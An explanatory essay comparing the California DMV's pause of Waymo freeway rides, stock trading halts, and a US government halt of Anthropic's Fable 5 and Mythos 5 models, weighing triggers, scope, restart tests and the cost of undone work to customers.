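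Waymo continued its rides on city streets. It also continued freeway tests with trained specialists in the car, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). These tests let Waymo check its corrections while a person can still take over.

It was the second such halt of the year. The DMV had restricted the cars after similar incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but its cars later drove into construction zones again. Trading in the funds that paused repeatedly on 24 August 2015 also restarted before the underlying problem had gone away.

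The new restriction has no end date and remains until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective action". The DMV's reported statements do not specify what would count, such as a number of miles without an incursion. Freeway rides were still suspended on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) wrote *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*.

### Compared with a trading pause

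| | US single-stock pause | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Waymo freeway rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | An automatic price rule | The Commerce Department | The DMV in California, Waymo elsewhere |
| Time until it takes effect | 15 seconds in a limit state | About seven hours at most | Unclear |
| Length | Usually five to ten minutes | About two and a half weeks for Fable 5 | At least nine days in California |
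| Scope | One share, on every exchange | Two models, for every user | Freeways only |
| What carries on | Trading in other shares | Older models and other companies' models | City rides and tests with specialists aboard |
| Test for restarting | Buy and sell orders balance at a permitted price | None published in advance | "Effective corrective action" |

The AI halts lasted much longer than trading halts, mainly because both companies had something to repair, unlike an exchange after prices fall. A car that drives into construction zones will probably do so again unless someone changes its software.

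Waymo was able to limit its halt to freeways because it can tell from a map whether a route uses one. It could also plan new trips around freeways, so no car had to stop in a fast lane. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so its halt was much broader than the order. Some customers were presumably in the middle of long tasks when access ended, but there seems to be no public count of the work they lost.

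An automatic rule might have worked for Waymo. Driving into a construction closure is a specific event, so the company could bar its whole fleet from a stretch of freeway as soon as one car does it. If the three cars near Burlingame arrived several minutes apart, such a rule might have kept the second and third out. The DMV could also suspend the permit automatically after a set number of incursions, though it would need a reliable way to learn of each one.

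It is harder to write such a rule for Fable 5, because some bypasses are far more dangerous than others. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

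A regulator could publish a score above which it would restrict a model. People would have to assign the score, so the trigger would be slower and easier to dispute than a share price. Anthropic also has an interest in the first criterion, because the June bypass would score low on it if other models can do the same. Still, even a rough published scale would improve on what Axios' *AI+ Government* described in June as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

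### Work that nobody does during the halt

Sellers have to wait out a five-minute trading pause and may get a worse price, but they can usually still sell afterwards. When an AI service stops for weeks, its work piles up unless an older model or a person can do it.

How much work a halt leaves undone depends mostly on how good the substitute model is. Suppose a software company gives Fable 5 a hundred tasks every weekday. During the halt, an older model can do 90 of them and the staff can do another four by hand. That leaves six undone each day, or 72 over the 12 weekdays from 15 to 30 June. If the older model could do only 50 a day, the total would be 552.

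Fable 5's customers had a good substitute when it was halted, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Opus 4.8 was only four points behind Fable 5 and ahead of every other model on an index of AI capability by the research company Artificial Analysis. Customers had also had Fable 5 for just three days, so few probably depended on it. But the index averages many kinds of task, and Anthropic said at the launch that Fable 5's lead over its older models was largest on long, complex work. Customers who had bought it for that work probably lost the most. It is not publicly known how many of them switched to Opus 4.8, to another company's model or to doing the work by hand.

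The most detailed complaint came from Legion, a San Jose start-up that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, saying it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously" (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion also argued that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact" (Business Today, 2026).

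That argument is weak for the halt that took place, because Legion's competitors lost Fable 5 as well. Competitors using another company's model lost nothing, but Legion could have moved to such a model too, though switching would have taken time. Legion's argument would be much stronger if Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, because American competitors with no foreign staff could then have kept using Fable 5. The law firm Steptoe suggested that global law firms might have to decide who may use which tools by citizenship instead of role.

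Mythos 5's users had more reason to complain. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other, so organisations that used it for defence had no equal substitute. More than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded a reversal within days (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*). Commerce restored access first to some of these organisations, on 26 June, which suggests that officials also saw the harm. By then they had gone without the model for two weeks, and there is no public estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired as a result.

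There is no published figure for the total cost to customers. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic warned that similar government actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) thought foreign customers might gradually switch to models made in their own countries.

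Some of the loss is temporary, because after the restart a company can run many copies of a model at once and clear its backlog faster than people could. But work due in June was still late, and most subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they had to pay extra.

A service that people have used for years would be harder to replace than one they have had for three days. Staff would also lose practice, as Bainbridge warned, so someone who could do four tasks a day by hand in the first year might manage only one by the fifth.

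Waymo's passengers could still get a ride in the city, or reach the same place by slower streets. Halting the whole service would have been far more disruptive. Fortune reported that the cars gave more than half a million rides a week, and that Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. If Waymo's analysis is right, sending those passengers back to human drivers would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented.

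The same figure is a poor argument for ending the freeway pause early because it covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, many of them on city streets. A good average can hide a fault that appears only at construction closures. Road crews bear most of the risk when a car drives into a closure, while the faster ride benefits passengers.
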